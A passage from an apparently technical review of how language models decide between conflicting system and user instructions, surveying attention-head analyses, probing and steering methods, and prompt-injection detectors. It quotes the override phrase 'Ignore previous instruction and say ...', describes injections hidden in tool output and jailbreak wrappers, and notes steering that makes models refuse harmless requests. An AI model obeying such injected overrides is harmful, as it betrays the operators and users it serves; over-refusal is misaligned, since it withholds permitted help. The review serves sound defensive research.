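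Even so, the contrast with 71.0% is large. Some of it may come from layout, since the system instruction is always the one further from the reply. The first word is also a poor guide in some of these conflicts, because "The" can begin either a five-word answer or a thirty-word one.

Key competition would not produce the opposite signs either. Attention weights are never negative, so a key can lower a word's score only through its value and the head's OV circuit. If the company's key took weight from the customer's in a head that copies, the customer's contribution in that head would shrink towards zero but stay positive. A negative contribution more closely resembles the effect of the suppression heads in GPT-2. Testing for competition with this method would require measuring the customer's contribution with and without the company's rule, but every prompt in Zeng's data contains both instructions.

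Measuring each head's direct effect on the output helps to find the heads that matter. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, intervening on heads chosen this way worked much better than intervening on a random half of all heads. Intervening only on the rejected heads was sometimes worse than not intervening at all.

### Pushing the activations towards the system

Researchers can use steering, changing a model's activations while it runs, to test whether a probe's direction affects the outcome. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did this with four conflicts: JSON or plain English, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings" as the first word. They trained a probe on each conflict at layer 12 and added the average of the four probes' directions to the residual stream.

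Strong steering can make a model's replies incoherent, and a program that checks for only one feature may still count them as correct. When the model was steered along one direction, 98.3% of replies were repetition loops, yet the checkers counted 27.6% of replies as following the system instruction. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore excluded broken replies from the rates below.

| Direction added | System compliance rate |
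| --- | --- |
| None | 0.132 |
| Probe for a single conflict, strength 5 | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Mean of the four probes, strength 5 | 0.395 |
| Mean of the four probes, strength 7 | 0.530 |
| Direction that best separates the outcomes | 0.156 |

The mean direction increased compliance with the system message for both lists and greetings, whichever of the two conflicting instructions the system message gave. This is the most informative result. For greetings, compliance rose above 0.65 whether the system message asked for "Hello" or "Greetings". A vector that simply made "Hello" more likely would have helped in one case and hurt in the other, so the effect must depend on which role gave which instruction. The evidence from the other two conflicts is less convincing. Steering made the model use plain English when the system message asked for it, but almost never made it use JSON when the system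 message asked for that. Some of the successes with tense were counted by mistake, because the checking program accepted any reply that avoided the past tense. One steered reply to a question about saving money began "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money".

The last row of the table seems puzzling, since the direction that best separates the outcomes barely changes them. The way that probe chooses its direction suggests a reason. It takes the difference between the average activations for the two outcomes and multiplies it by the inverse of their covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

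$$
\theta = \Sigma^{-1} (\mu_{\text{system}} - \mu_{\text{user}}) .
$$

In a hypothetical residual stream with two independent directions, the outcomes differ by 2 on average along the first, with a standard deviation of 4, and by only 0.2 along the second, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The formula divides each difference by the variance, which gives 0.125 and 80, so $\theta$ points almost entirely along the second direction. The outcomes are easy to distinguish there because they are four standard deviations apart. But later layers may hardly use that direction, and a push of even one unit along it moves the activations 20 standard deviations, far outside anything the model normally produces. That would fit the refusals and repetition that this steering caused.

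The three probing methods Balp-Straffon and colleagues used also found directions with little in common, with average cosine similarities between 0.02 and 0.30. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a medical model, where two kinds of direction classified the model's errors about equally well but pointed different ways. An accurate probe therefore doesn't identify the direction the model uses.

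The mean direction has a causal effect in one model, on four conflicts. The effect could work through key competition, because a vector added at layer 12 changes the queries of every later head and might make those heads attend more to system keys. It could also work through the later MLP layers, because the vector changes their inputs too. Measuring attention scores with and without steering would help separate these explanations, but Balp-Straffon and colleagues measured replies.

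Zeng had less success trying to transfer the model's obedience to majorities from the social conflicts. This involved adding the difference between the model's average activations on consensus prompts and on system-user prompts. At the same strength, the model used the word "like" 20 times when the system instruction required at least ten uses, and 339 times when it required fewer than two. Zeng concludes that the vector amplifies instruction following regardless of role. But the vector may just damage the text, since a random vector of the same magnitude also shortened the answers in one of two word-count tests.

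### Where in the network the outcome can still change

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, replaced activations instead of adding to them. Their system message restricted the model to discussing a fictional company's products, and users tried to override it. When the model was about to obey the user, the researchers replaced the residual stream vector at the prompt's last token, in one layer, with the average vector from runs in which the model had refused.

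In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, a probe could detect the attack from the first layer onwards. Overwriting the vector at layer 16 turned only 15.5% of the obedient replies into refusals, whereas overwriting it at layer 24 turned 90.5%. Differences between prompts don't fully explain the effect, because on prompts that the model sometimes obeyed and sometimes refused, the same change at layer 24 raised the refusal rate from 57% to 93%. A random vector of the same size lowered it to 15%.

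However, most of the signal that determines which instruction the model follows was already in the residual stream before layer 24. Replacing only that layer's attention output changed 21.4% of replies, and so did replacing only its MLP output. Wen and colleagues conclude that earlier layers build up the signal step by step.

The weak effect at early layers does not show that the model decides late, because the experiment changes only one position. If the model had resolved the conflict at the user's words by layer 10, heads in layers 11 to 23 could still carry the result to the last position and undo the change. Steering worked at layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, earlier in relative depth than any strong effect Wen and colleagues found, though the model and method were different.

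The size of the effect also depended on the attacks. With more varied wording, the peak fell to about 12%. For instructions hidden in retrieved text, the average vector from that set of prompts changed 43.3% of replies, the same share as a random vector. An average vector from direct attacks changed 95.5% of replies on a smaller set.

### Heads that respond to a conflict

*Don't Forget the Enjoin* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) looks for the heads involved by comparing a model's attention patterns on normal prompts and on prompts with a conflict. It selects the heads whose patterns differ most, which it calls focal heads. Its method, FocalLoRA, then trains only the query and key matrices of those heads so that they attend more to the system message.

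An overlapping team, Wan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnose, Localize, Align*, uses a similar score in a method called SAIL, for systems in which several models work together. Each head's score is a weighted sum of three measures,

$$
S = \lambda_1 \Delta_{\text{mag}} + \lambda_2 \Delta_{\text{dir}} + \lambda_3 \Delta_{\text{dist}} .
$$

One measure adds up the absolute changes in all the attention weights, another is one minus the cosine similarity of the two patterns, and a third measures how differently each query position distributes its weight in the two cases. The highest-scoring heads cluster in layers 18 to 22 of Llama-3.1-8B and 19 to 23 of Qwen2.5-7B.

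This clustering is real, but the score would miss the simplest kind of priority head, one with a fixed role bonus. In the four-key example, such a head gives the company's key 0.95 of the weight whether the customer asks for English or French. Its attention pattern doesn't change, so its drift score would be zero. The method can find heads whose bonus depends on a conflict, but it will also find heads that react to a conflict without helping to settle it.

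The score may also pick out heads that react to the wording. In one example pair that Wan and colleagues use to illustrate their data, the system message asks for the number 1, and the conflicting user message tells the model to ignore the system and output 2. A head that always attends to words like "ignore" would score highly. Comparing two compatible requests whose wording differs as much would show how much drift comes from wording alone. The score also doesn't distinguish which text gained weight, so a head that shifts attention toward the system message counts the same as one that shifts it toward the user's.

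In Llama-3.1-8B, Zeng's probes came close to their peak accuracy in predicting the outcome by about layer 10. If they were detecting a decision already made, the heads in layers 18 to 22 could only carry it out. But those heads could still be where the choice happens if the probes were mostly detecting the content of the prompt. Tuning the selected layers does improve compliance, but it could do so in either case.

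### Attention that moves to the injected instruction

The observation closest to key competition comes from work on detecting prompt injection attacks. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) gave models an instruction, such as correcting the grammar of a text, and hid a second instruction in the text. It measured how much the last token of the prompt attended to the original instruction. In some heads, that attention dropped sharply when the second instruction was present, and much of it shifted to the second instruction. The paper calls this the distraction effect.

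To find these heads, they used 30 random sentences, with and without an added "Ignore previous instruction and say ...", and measured each head's average attention to the original instruction. They kept a head if its average without the attack, minus four standard deviations, was higher than its average with the attack, plus four standard deviations. Only about 0.3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, or roughly three, passed. Using the average attention of these heads to detect attacks in a public test set gave an AUC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 using all heads.

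Because keys compete for attention, a new key that matches the query inevitably draws some attention away from the original instruction. Hung and colleagues found that adding harmless text lowered attention to the instruction only slightly, so the content of the injected text matters as well as its length. This is good evidence that original and injected instructions compete for attention in the same heads.

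It isn't evidence of a priority rule in those heads. A head that enforced the ranking would shift little attention to a lower-ranked instruction. In the four-key example, adding the German sentence lowers the weight on the company's rule only from 0.952 to 0.950. The selection rule would probably not choose such a head, so Attention Tracker tends to pick heads in which a higher-ranked instruction loses weight to a lower-ranked one. These may be the heads where the hierarchy fails, or they may have no role in it.

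Attention weights also don't show whether the instructions competed within a head or the conflict was resolved before it. Distinguishing the two requires the scores before softmax, but Attention Tracker, SAIL and Zeng's attributions all use the weights after softmax.

Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested Attention Tracker on the kind of attack the travel assistant faces, where instructions are hidden in tool output. They used the same five models as Hung and colleagues and fixed an error in how the original code located the two texts.

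| Test set | Average AUC |
| --- | --- |
| deepset (single messages) | 0.97 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (agents with tools) | 0.72 |
| AgentDojo (agents with long tool outputs) | 0.57 |

On AgentDojo, the method did little better than guessing. The sample was small, at 51 cases, but the way it failed is informative. In Qwen2-1.5B, 41.7% of heads gave the user's instruction a *larger* share of their attention when the tool output contained an attack, while on deepset and LLMail-Inject nearly all heads moved the other way. If an attack only added keys and every existing score stayed the same, the instruction's share could only fall. In the heads where it rose, the attack must have replaced other text that drew attention or changed the queries or keys. (About a quarter of the heads didn't have a stable direction when Kawasaki and Lee resampled the data, so the exact percentage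 means little.)

All these tests detect whether an attack is present, not whether the model obeys it. Hung and colleagues found that types of attack with higher success rates drew more attention away from the original instruction, but they compared only a handful of types, which also differed in wording and length. It is better to compare runs in which the model obeys with runs in which it doesn't. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) does this for jailbreaks, in which the attacker wraps a harmful request in text meant to get past the model's safety training. The wrappers consistently drew attention, and drew it equally whether or not the model complied. Removing certain heads, however, made the model comply less often. This agrees with the argument in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) that intervening on heads gives stronger evidence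 than observing where they attend.

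## Does shifting attention change which instruction wins?

Giving a system instruction more attention weight makes a model more likely to follow it. Researchers get the same effect, and often a stronger one, by leaving attention weights unchanged and enlarging the value vectors of the instruction's tokens. Both edits increase the instruction's influence, so neither result shows how an unedited model chooses between two instructions.

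### Adding points to an instruction's scores

Attention steering changes attention weights while a model runs. Suppose we multiply the weight of every token in a chosen span by $m$, then rescale all the weights so that they sum to one again. Each weight is proportional to the exponential of its score, and

$$
m\,e^{s_i} = e^{s_i + \ln m},
$$

so this is the same as adding $\ln m$ to the span's scores before softmax. The extra weight comes from the other keys, which makes attention steering a direct intervention on key competition. It gives the span the kind of fixed bonus that a priority head would give, except that the experimenter decides which text receives it.

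With two scores swapped in the four-key head, the customer's request for French scores 9 and the company's English-only rule scores 6, so the rule gets 0.047 of the attention weight. Multiplying the rule's weight by 20 and renormalizing has the same effect as adding about 3 points to its score, and brings it level with the request. Multiplying by 400 instead gives the rule 0.95 of the weight.

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, an early version of this method. A user marks part of a prompt for emphasis, and PASTA multiplies the attention weights of all unmarked tokens by 0.01 in selected heads. After rescaling, this is equivalent to adding 4.6 points to the marked tokens' scores, which would raise the weight on the company's rule from 0.047 to 0.83 in the swapped head. To select the heads, the researchers steered each one alone on 1,000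 examples from each of four tasks and kept those that ranked near the top on every task.

LLaMA-7B averaged 95.5 on the four tasks with PASTA, compared with 73.5 for the best prompting method. It averaged 85.9 on tasks that were not used to select the heads. In one task, each prompt contained an old fact and a newer one that replaced it, such as a change in the sport someone plays. LLaMA-7B favored the newer fact 58.5% of the time without PASTA and 99.6% of the time when PASTA emphasized that fact. Both facts have keys in the prompt, so shifting attention between them can change which one the model uses, but neither fact outranks the other by its source.

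*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) presents SpotLight, a method that sets a target $\psi^*$ for the instruction's share of attention. If a head gives the instruction's tokens a share $\psi$ below the target, SpotLight adds $\ln(\psi^*/\psi)$ to those tokens' attention scores. It doesn't change heads that already reach the target. With the paper's usual target of 0.1, an adjusted head gives the instruction between 0.091 and 0.1 of its attention.

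They tested seven models on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. They report average gains of 26% in prompts with every instruction followed and 17% in individual instructions followed. However, in their per-model results, only the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, matches those figures. The gains across all seven models average about 18% and 13%.

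A minimum of a tenth of the weight would still leave the request for French with 0.90 in the swapped head. But in a head that puts most of its weight on an attention sink, a tenth could produce the largest part of the head's output. The minimum also helped in longer conversations. Over five turns, accuracy fell by 18.2% on average without SpotLight and by 9.3% with it, as one would expect if instructions lose weight when more text competes with them.

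Guardieiro and colleagues' method, InstABoost, adds a constant bonus of up to 3 points in every head and layer. They compared it with PASTA and SpotLight on 15 tasks using Llama-3-8B. The table shows average success rates.

| Type of task | Instruction alone | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona | 0.860 | 0.885 | 0.790 | 0.925 |
| Emotion | 0.693 | 0.823 | 0.927 | 0.880 |
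| Jailbreak | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.594 |
| Question answering | 0.625 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.625 |
| Avoiding toxicity | 0.640 | 0.580 | 0.580 | 0.620 |

The largest gain is in the jailbreak tasks, where success means getting past the model's refusals. But adding a random vector to the residual stream succeeded on these tasks 82.5% of the time, so almost any disturbance may break those refusals. The gains for personas and emotions are better evidence that the extra attention made the instruction itself more effective.

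Too much attention to the instruction leaves too little for the question, as Guardieiro and colleagues' theory predicts. They told the model to sound sad and asked how it defined art. With SpotLight's target raised to 0.4, the reply expressed sadness but never discussed art. Venkateswaran and Contractor found a similar problem with system messages that forbade harmful topics. Higher targets made the models refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones that merely sounded harmful. PASTA made two of their models refuse every harmless request.

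The experiments seem to disagree about which heads to steer. On a task that required JSON, LLaMA-7B did worse when Zhang and colleagues steered all its heads than when they steered none. On Llama 3.1 8B, Venkateswaran and Contractor got their best results from steering all heads, while steering a single layer often did more harm than good. The most likely reason is that the methods differ in strength. Zhang and colleagues' 4.6-point bonus, applied in every head, can take most of the attention weight from everything else in the prompt, whereas SpotLight adds only enough to bring the instruction's share to a tenth. Neither result shows which heads, if any, rank instructions.

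### Changing what an instruction sends

In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng and three colleagues later turned span attribution into V-Steer, a method for enforcing the hierarchy. Span attribution measures how much a stretch of prompt contributes to the next word through attention. V-Steer works on the cache, where a model stores the prompt's keys and values to avoid recomputing them for every new word.

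V-Steer runs the prompt through the model once and finds heads in which the user's instruction contributes more to the predicted first word than the system instruction does. In those heads, it multiplies the cached values of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user's instruction by 0.25. The model then writes its reply from the edited cache. The edit does not directly change the keys or the softmax.

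Zeng and colleagues tested V-Steer on conflicts from *Control Illusion*, in four settings that varied the length of the instructions and whether the system and user messages both repeated the task. The table gives the range of system compliance rates across these settings. "Exact words" means V-Steer edited only the words of the two conflicting instructions, and "whole messages" means it edited everything in both messages.

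| Model | No steering | Exact words | Whole messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.6–10.8% | 79.2–85.6% | 49.0–84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8–10.1% | 70.2–75.9% | 68.6–73.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.3–17.8% | 74.9–92.0% | 80.3–89.4% |

By comparison, adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message never raised compliance above 32% and barely changed which heads favoured the user's instruction.

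These results rule out the explanation that the models fail because they never extract the information they need from the system message. V-Steer only makes existing vectors longer or shorter, so it can't supply missing information. After the edit, Llama-3.1-8B obeys the system in about four out of five conflicts, so its cache must already contain what it needs to follow the system's instruction in most of the conflicts where it normally disobeys the system.

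The experimenter chooses which instruction V-Steer favours, so the results don't show that the cache also records the instruction's authority. When Zeng and colleagues used the method against the social cues, enlarging the values of the intern's instruction and shrinking those of the CEO's, Llama-3.1-8B's rate of following the CEO fell from 42.1% to 14.9%.

### Harder conflicts and side effects

The gains were smaller on IHEval, which covers more roles and kinds of tasks. The table compares V-Steer with HieraCRO, a method that trains the model on conflicts between system and user instructions. The reminder is a paragraph in the prompt that states the ranking.

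| Model | No steering | V-Steer | V-Steer and reminder | HieraCRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42.8 | 63.8 | 65.6 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.1 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 52.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4 | 38.3 | 47.6 | 46.5 |

V-Steer's gains varied widely between tasks. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the score for single-turn formatting rules from 14.5 to 77.1, but raised the score for keeping a system message secret only from 11.3 to 19.4. On a classification task, the score rose from 0.1 to 8.4 with the reminder alone, 34.1 with V-Steer alone, and 99.2 with both. Perhaps the model could apply the stated ranking only once the system's instruction had enough influence, though the experiment doesn't test that.

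V-Steer had almost no effect on conflicts between users and tools. This is weak evidence about the hierarchy, because Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.9 and 0.0 on the two tool tasks even when all the instructions agreed.

A model can also score high on resistance to hijacking because its replies are incoherent. In a smaller test with 30 examples per task, increasing the multiplier on system values from 2.5 to 5 raised resistance from 30% to 90%, but the classification score fell from about 95 to about 25. Zeng and colleagues attribute the apparent gain in safety to replies too incoherent to carry out the attack.

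To test how much the edits harmed general ability, they edited whole messages, because ordinary test questions contain no conflicting words. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 66.1 to 57.6 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and by about 2 points on IFEval and on a set of reasoning tasks. Shrinking the user's values by only a quarter kept MMLU at 64.2 and still raised system compliance from 6.8% to 60.6%. The larger loss makes sense because the user's message contains the exam question.

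### Why both edits work

Zeng and colleagues also tried attention steering on the *Control Illusion* conflicts, applying PASTA's reweighting either to the heads that V-Steer selects or to all heads. Compliance reached 58% to 79%, lower than with V-Steer in every setting. This isn't evidence that values matter more than attention weights, as the mathematics of a single head shows.

If $m_i$ is the multiplier for token $i$, the two methods make the head write

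$$
h_{\text{values}} = W_O \sum_i m_i a_i v_i
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
h_{\text{attention}} = \frac{W_O \sum_i m_i a_i v_i}{\sum_i m_i a_i} .
$$

Both edits have the same numerator, so with the same multipliers and inputs they produce the same blend of English and French, and only its strength differs. V-Steer's default multipliers change the ratio between the two instructions by a factor of 14, equivalent to a 2.6-point change in attention score.

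In the swapped head, the company's rule starts with 0.047 of the weight and the customer's request with 0.950. V-Steer changes their contributions to 0.17 and 0.24, while attention steering with the same multipliers changes them to 0.41 and 0.59. The customer's request still leads by the same ratio in both cases, but V-Steer has cut its contribution by three-quarters, so other heads can more easily outweigh it. Attention steering only redistributes the head's weight, which must still sum to one. This difference could explain part of V-Steer's advantage, whether the unedited model chooses through its keys, its values or an MLP layer.

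The comparison also depends on when the edits happen. V-Steer changes the cache once, after the model has read the prompt. Attention steering acts again at every new word, which made it 2.4 times slower than V-Steer.

### How many heads does it take?

If a few heads enforced precedence, editing those heads should have nearly the full effect, and editing others should have almost none. Zeng and colleagues tried editing several different selections of heads in Llama-3.1-8B. A reply counts as collapsed if it keeps repeating the same sequence of five tokens.

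| Heads edited | System compliance rate | Collapsed replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.8% | – |
| Those V-Steer selects | 83.5% | 0.02% |
| All | 83.9% | 0.29% |
| A random half | 58.6% | 0.35% |
| Those V-Steer rejects | 5.4% | 0.38% |

These compliance rates come from one of the four settings, and the other three show much the same pattern. Editing all the heads caused 14 times as many collapses as editing the selected ones, but still fewer than one in 300.

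Selection evidently matters, since editing the rejected heads did not improve compliance. But V-Steer may select a very large share of the heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, four heads share each set of stored values, and V-Steer edits the set if any of the four favours the user. If each head independently had a 50% chance of favouring the user, V-Steer would edit 15 of every 16 sets on average. It would then be editing nearly all the heads, which would explain why the top two results are so close.

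The random half, which produced about two-thirds of the full gain, is more informative. If a single head made the choice, a random half would produce nearly all of the gain or almost none, depending on whether it included that head. A partial gain fits better with influence spread over many heads, which counts against a compact precedence circuit. This evidence isn't decisive, because a random half could include two heads from a three-head circuit. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* leaves for future work the question of whether the selected heads form a stable circuit for role priority.

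Another experiment in the paper bears on whether the competition happens within heads. A variant called V-Auto is meant to locate the two conflicting instructions without being given their positions. It sorts the heads of one layer into two groups by their attention patterns, assuming that some heads attend mainly to the system's instruction and others to the user's. In one example, the two groups did attend to different instructions. If that were typical, the instructions would compete when the heads' outputs are added, not as keys within one head. However, V-Auto raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance to only 34.2% in the setting where editing whole messages reached 82.9%. The sorting method also always returns two groups, even if the heads don't divide that way.

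More generally, a successful edit is limited evidence of where a mechanism is located. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) warned that such an edit doesn't show that the edited component was necessary, or that it was the best one to change. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tested this on heads that earlier work had identified as seeming to govern whether a model answers truthfully. Simple edits to those heads worked much better than the same edits to random ones. But when the experimenters searched for the best possible edit in each case, 16 random heads often steered the model just as well as the identified ones. V-Steer's selected heads could likewise owe some of their advantage over a random half to the particular multipliers.

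### Training queries and keys

FocalLoRA changes attention permanently by training the query and key weights of the heads that Shi and colleagues selected as sensitive to conflicts. On Llama-8B, they trained about 1.5 million parameters, 0.0188% of the total, and compliance with system instructions rose by 35.52%.

This is stronger evidence about attention scores than V-Steer provides. The training doesn't change the value matrices or MLP layers, so any change in behaviour must start with where the selected heads attend. Changing attention scores is therefore enough to make Llama-8B follow the system prompt more often.

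Other models may not use the selected heads to prioritise system text, and Llama-8B may not use them in the conflicts it already gets right. Training could have created a preference for system text that the heads never had. It could also have changed what the heads gather in earlier layers, with a later MLP layer determining which instruction wins. Edits to random heads can also work well once they are optimised, so the gain doesn't prove that the selected heads had a special role before training. Training the same number of random heads would help test whether they did.

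Wan and colleagues' related method, SAIL, is less constrained. It adds trainable adjustments to the query, key, value and output matrices in every layer that contains a selected head. Improvements from SAIL could therefore come from changes in what heads copy as well as where they attend.

### Steering with attention held fixed

Researchers can separate those two routes by blocking one of them. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, did this for refusal. They used a vector that makes a model refuse harmless requests when added to the residual stream and comply with harmful ones when subtracted. For each new word, they ran the model without the vector and recorded all its attention weights, then ran it with the vector while holding the weights at the recorded values.

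Freezing the attention weights reduced the steering effect by only 8.83% on average across Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Freezing the values instead reduced it by 64%, and removing the steering vector from the MLP inputs reduced it by about 45%. The vector mostly changed what heads copied and what MLP layers computed, with little effect on where heads attended.

Some of that follows from adding the same vector $r$ at every position. Leaving out normalisation and positional encoding, every key in the next layer changed by $W_K r$. This adds the same number to all of a query's scores, and softmax cancels it, so the change to the keys could hardly have contributed in that layer. Attention could still have shifted, because the change to the query doesn't cancel. Every value changed by $W_V r$, and because the attention weights sum to one, that whole change reached the head's output.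 An intervention of this kind is likely to act through values even in a model that normally relies on its keys.

Refusal also differs from an instruction conflict because a model can refuse a harmful request without comparing two instructions in its prompt. In that case, there may be no competition between keys for the vector to influence.

The same test would be useful for the vector that Balp-Straffon and colleagues used to raise Llama-3.1-8B's system compliance rate from 0.132 to 0.530. If compliance stayed near 0.530 with the attention weights frozen, the vector would not be working by changing the competition between keys. If compliance fell back towards 0.132, the vector's effect would require shifts in attention, though an earlier layer might still have determined which way attention shifted.

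## What else could settle precedence, and how could the explanations be told apart?

A model could follow the company's English-only rule over the customer's request for French without any competition between keys. A later layer could suppress the request after attention heads have read both instructions, or an earlier layer could mark the request as overruled. The rule's tokens could have stronger value vectors. The model could favour text at a particular place in the prompt, regardless of its role, or it could decide which instruction to follow in written reasoning. These mechanisms should affect scores, weights and values differently, so an experiment on an open model could separate them.

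### Reading both instructions, then suppressing one

If a later layer suppresses the losing instruction, that instruction's value still reaches the opening marker of the reply, and the later layer cancels it there. GPT-2 small has heads that work roughly like this, attending to "Google" in the prompt and lowering its score. Ortu and colleagues traced about 70% of the network's total suppression of the copied word to two heads. Removing both cut the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

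Suppression may have limited effect in other models. Campregher and colleagues point out that when Yu, Merullo and Pavlick strengthened the heads that promote the factual answer in Pythia-1.4B, factual answers never exceeded 20%. A head that suppresses all copying can't enforce a ranking by itself. If the prompt contains both "English" and "French", the head would need a role label, or a signal from an earlier layer, to suppress the right one.

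### Marking an instruction as overruled

An earlier layer would have to write the "overruled" mark at the customer's words, before the reply begins. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report something similar in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*. In their task, the prompt lists what seven boxes contain, gives instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and then asks what one box holds.

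CodeLlama-13B gathers the relevant information in parallel once it has identified which box matters. It apparently doesn't keep a running picture of all seven boxes, as a person might. At the last token, probes could tell whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, but probes for the location of every mentioned object stayed below 30%. The model handles "remove" with a tag that suppresses the object's name everywhere, which Tang and colleagues call fragile. If two boxes each held a jar and the prompt removed only one jar, such a tag would tend to suppress "jar" for both boxes. A tag that suppressed French in the same way might stop the travel assistant from giving a museum's French name.

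Marks can also only affect later tokens. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, used sentences like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", where "the deer" first looks like the object of "hunted". A model computes its vectors for "the deer" before it reaches "ran", and can't revise them. Across 22 models, the abandoned reading still influenced the structure of later sentences about three-quarters as much as a sentence in which the noun really was the object. Replacing the vectors for "the deer" removed almost all of this influence in the two largest models.

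In eight of nine models, an old value also kept affecting predictions after a later sentence had replaced it, and in most of them the effect came through positions after the original statement. Hiding the overruled words from the reply might therefore not remove their influence. For the travel assistant, a mark could handle the company's rule, which comes first, but it couldn't change the vector at "French" when the customer later switches to Italian.

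### Sending a stronger value

The company's words could get the same attention weight as the customer's but push the output more strongly towards the company's language. V-Steer shows that enlarging value vectors can change which instruction the model follows, but it doesn't show that unedited models rely on such a difference.

A fixed difference in strength wouldn't produce an if-else rule. Per unit of attention weight, the request would push the output towards French equally hard whether or not the company had a rule, and the rule would prevail only because its push was stronger. If the rule's value were three times as strong as a request's, four French requests, each with the same attention weight as the rule, would outweigh it.

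### Favouring a position

A preference for early or late text can look like a preference for a role. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated the two by sending the same instructions in different places. Their benchmark, WhoWins, has 1,080 scenarios with up to five incompatible instructions, which come from the operator (the company running the agent), a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved memory note. They tested 14 open models, most with written reasoning both off and on, for a total of 26 configurations. The table shows the ranges within each family, counting only replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions.

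| | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later line wins (user, tool and memory in either order) | 69–89% | 60–81% | 51–58% |
| Operator's line wins when it comes first | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |

Qwen 3 mostly follows the latest text, while gpt-oss mostly follows the operator. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank roles, but the families differ in other ways, including their chat formats.

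The boundary between messages also affects which instruction wins. When a user's line and a memory note were in the same message, the first line won 72% to 95% of the time. In separate messages its share was 20 to 61 points lower, although the text and roles were the same. This makes the System Authority Delta of Balp-Straffon and colleagues harder to interpret, because their control puts both instructions in one user message, whereas the real conflict spans two. Part of the negative Delta in the two Llama models could come from the boundary rather than the system role. Laddha and colleagues didn't test Llama, so this remains a guess.

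To isolate the effect of the role, they compared a real system message with the same labelled text in a user message. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the operator's line won 6 to 49 points less often as a real system message, across all 26 configurations. Chat templates also put the tool descriptions in the system message, so the line's surroundings changed along with its role. In format tasks, which had no tools, using a real system message raised the operator's share on gpt-oss by 11 to 14 points.

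The most useful comparison for separating the mechanisms puts the operator's line after the conflicting one. In that order, gpt-oss followed the operator's line 88% of the time when it was a real developer message, but only 54% to 63% of the time when it was labelled user text. Position can't explain the difference, because it was the same in both cases. A mark on the conflicting line's words can't explain it either, because the model computed their vectors before it reached the operator's line. A mark somewhere later in the text could, since the task came after both lines.

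WhoWins also offers an indirect test of fixed attention scores. Under softmax, adding a third key doesn't change the ratio between the weights of the first two. In the four-key example, the customer's key has 20 times the weight of the web page's key whether or not the company's rule is present. If replies mirrored these weights, they would follow what choice theorists call Luce's axiom, and results from two-way conflicts would predict results from three-way and five-way ones.

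Laddha and colleagues fitted models of this kind to the two-way results. Giving each source its own strength improved predictions over those based on position alone for both gpt-oss models and 10 of 14 Qwen 3.5 configurations, but for only 3 of 10 Qwen 3 configurations. Including whether a line came before or after the task improved predictions in every configuration. But a reply may not reflect the weights of any one head, so accurate predictions are weak evidence of key competition.

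Position can also settle precedence through attention competition, if keys from later text get a bonus in the attention score. The keys would then compete on position instead of role. A purely positional rule would probably be least reliable for text in the middle of the stream, where the customer's request is. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that nine models could use position to retrieve facts from the start and end of a prompt, but not reliably from the middle.

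### Working it out in writing

A model that reasons in writing before it replies might write "The system message requires English, so I'll ignore the request for French". That sentence is then in the context just before the reply, and an attention head can copy from it.

Models also settle conflicts without mentioning them. Keyword searches flagged at most 2.92% of the replies in WhoWins as pointing out a conflict or hedging. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five models two opposing personas with equal authority, such as a risk-seeking and a risk-averse one. The models raised the conflict in 96% of responses when asked directly whether the personas were compatible, but did not mention it in half of their responses to ordinary tasks. Both results cover only the visible replies, so the models may have mentioned the conflicts in their reasoning.

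Turning reasoning on helps most when the prompt spells out the ranking. When instructions had numbered priorities beside them, reasoning raised the share of Qwen3.5-122B's replies that followed the ranking from 76% to 95%. With ordinary roles, reasoning made four of five Qwen 3 sizes follow a system message that came first over a conflicting instruction more often, but made five of seven Qwen 3.5 sizes do so less often.

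### Where written reasoning goes wrong

A written trace lets researchers ask which step failed. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, sorted wrong replies into three groups. In an identification failure, the reasoning omits or misstates a relevant instruction. In a resolution failure, the reasoning states the instructions correctly but ranks them wrongly. In a realization failure, the reasoning reaches the right decision but the reply doesn't follow it.

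The study took conflicts between system and user instructions from IHEval and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the two instructions. At each length, it tested 541 conflicts over rules such as word counts and 1,860 over safety, such as attempts to extract a secret. A program checked the replies, and a language model then read the reasoning behind each failure.

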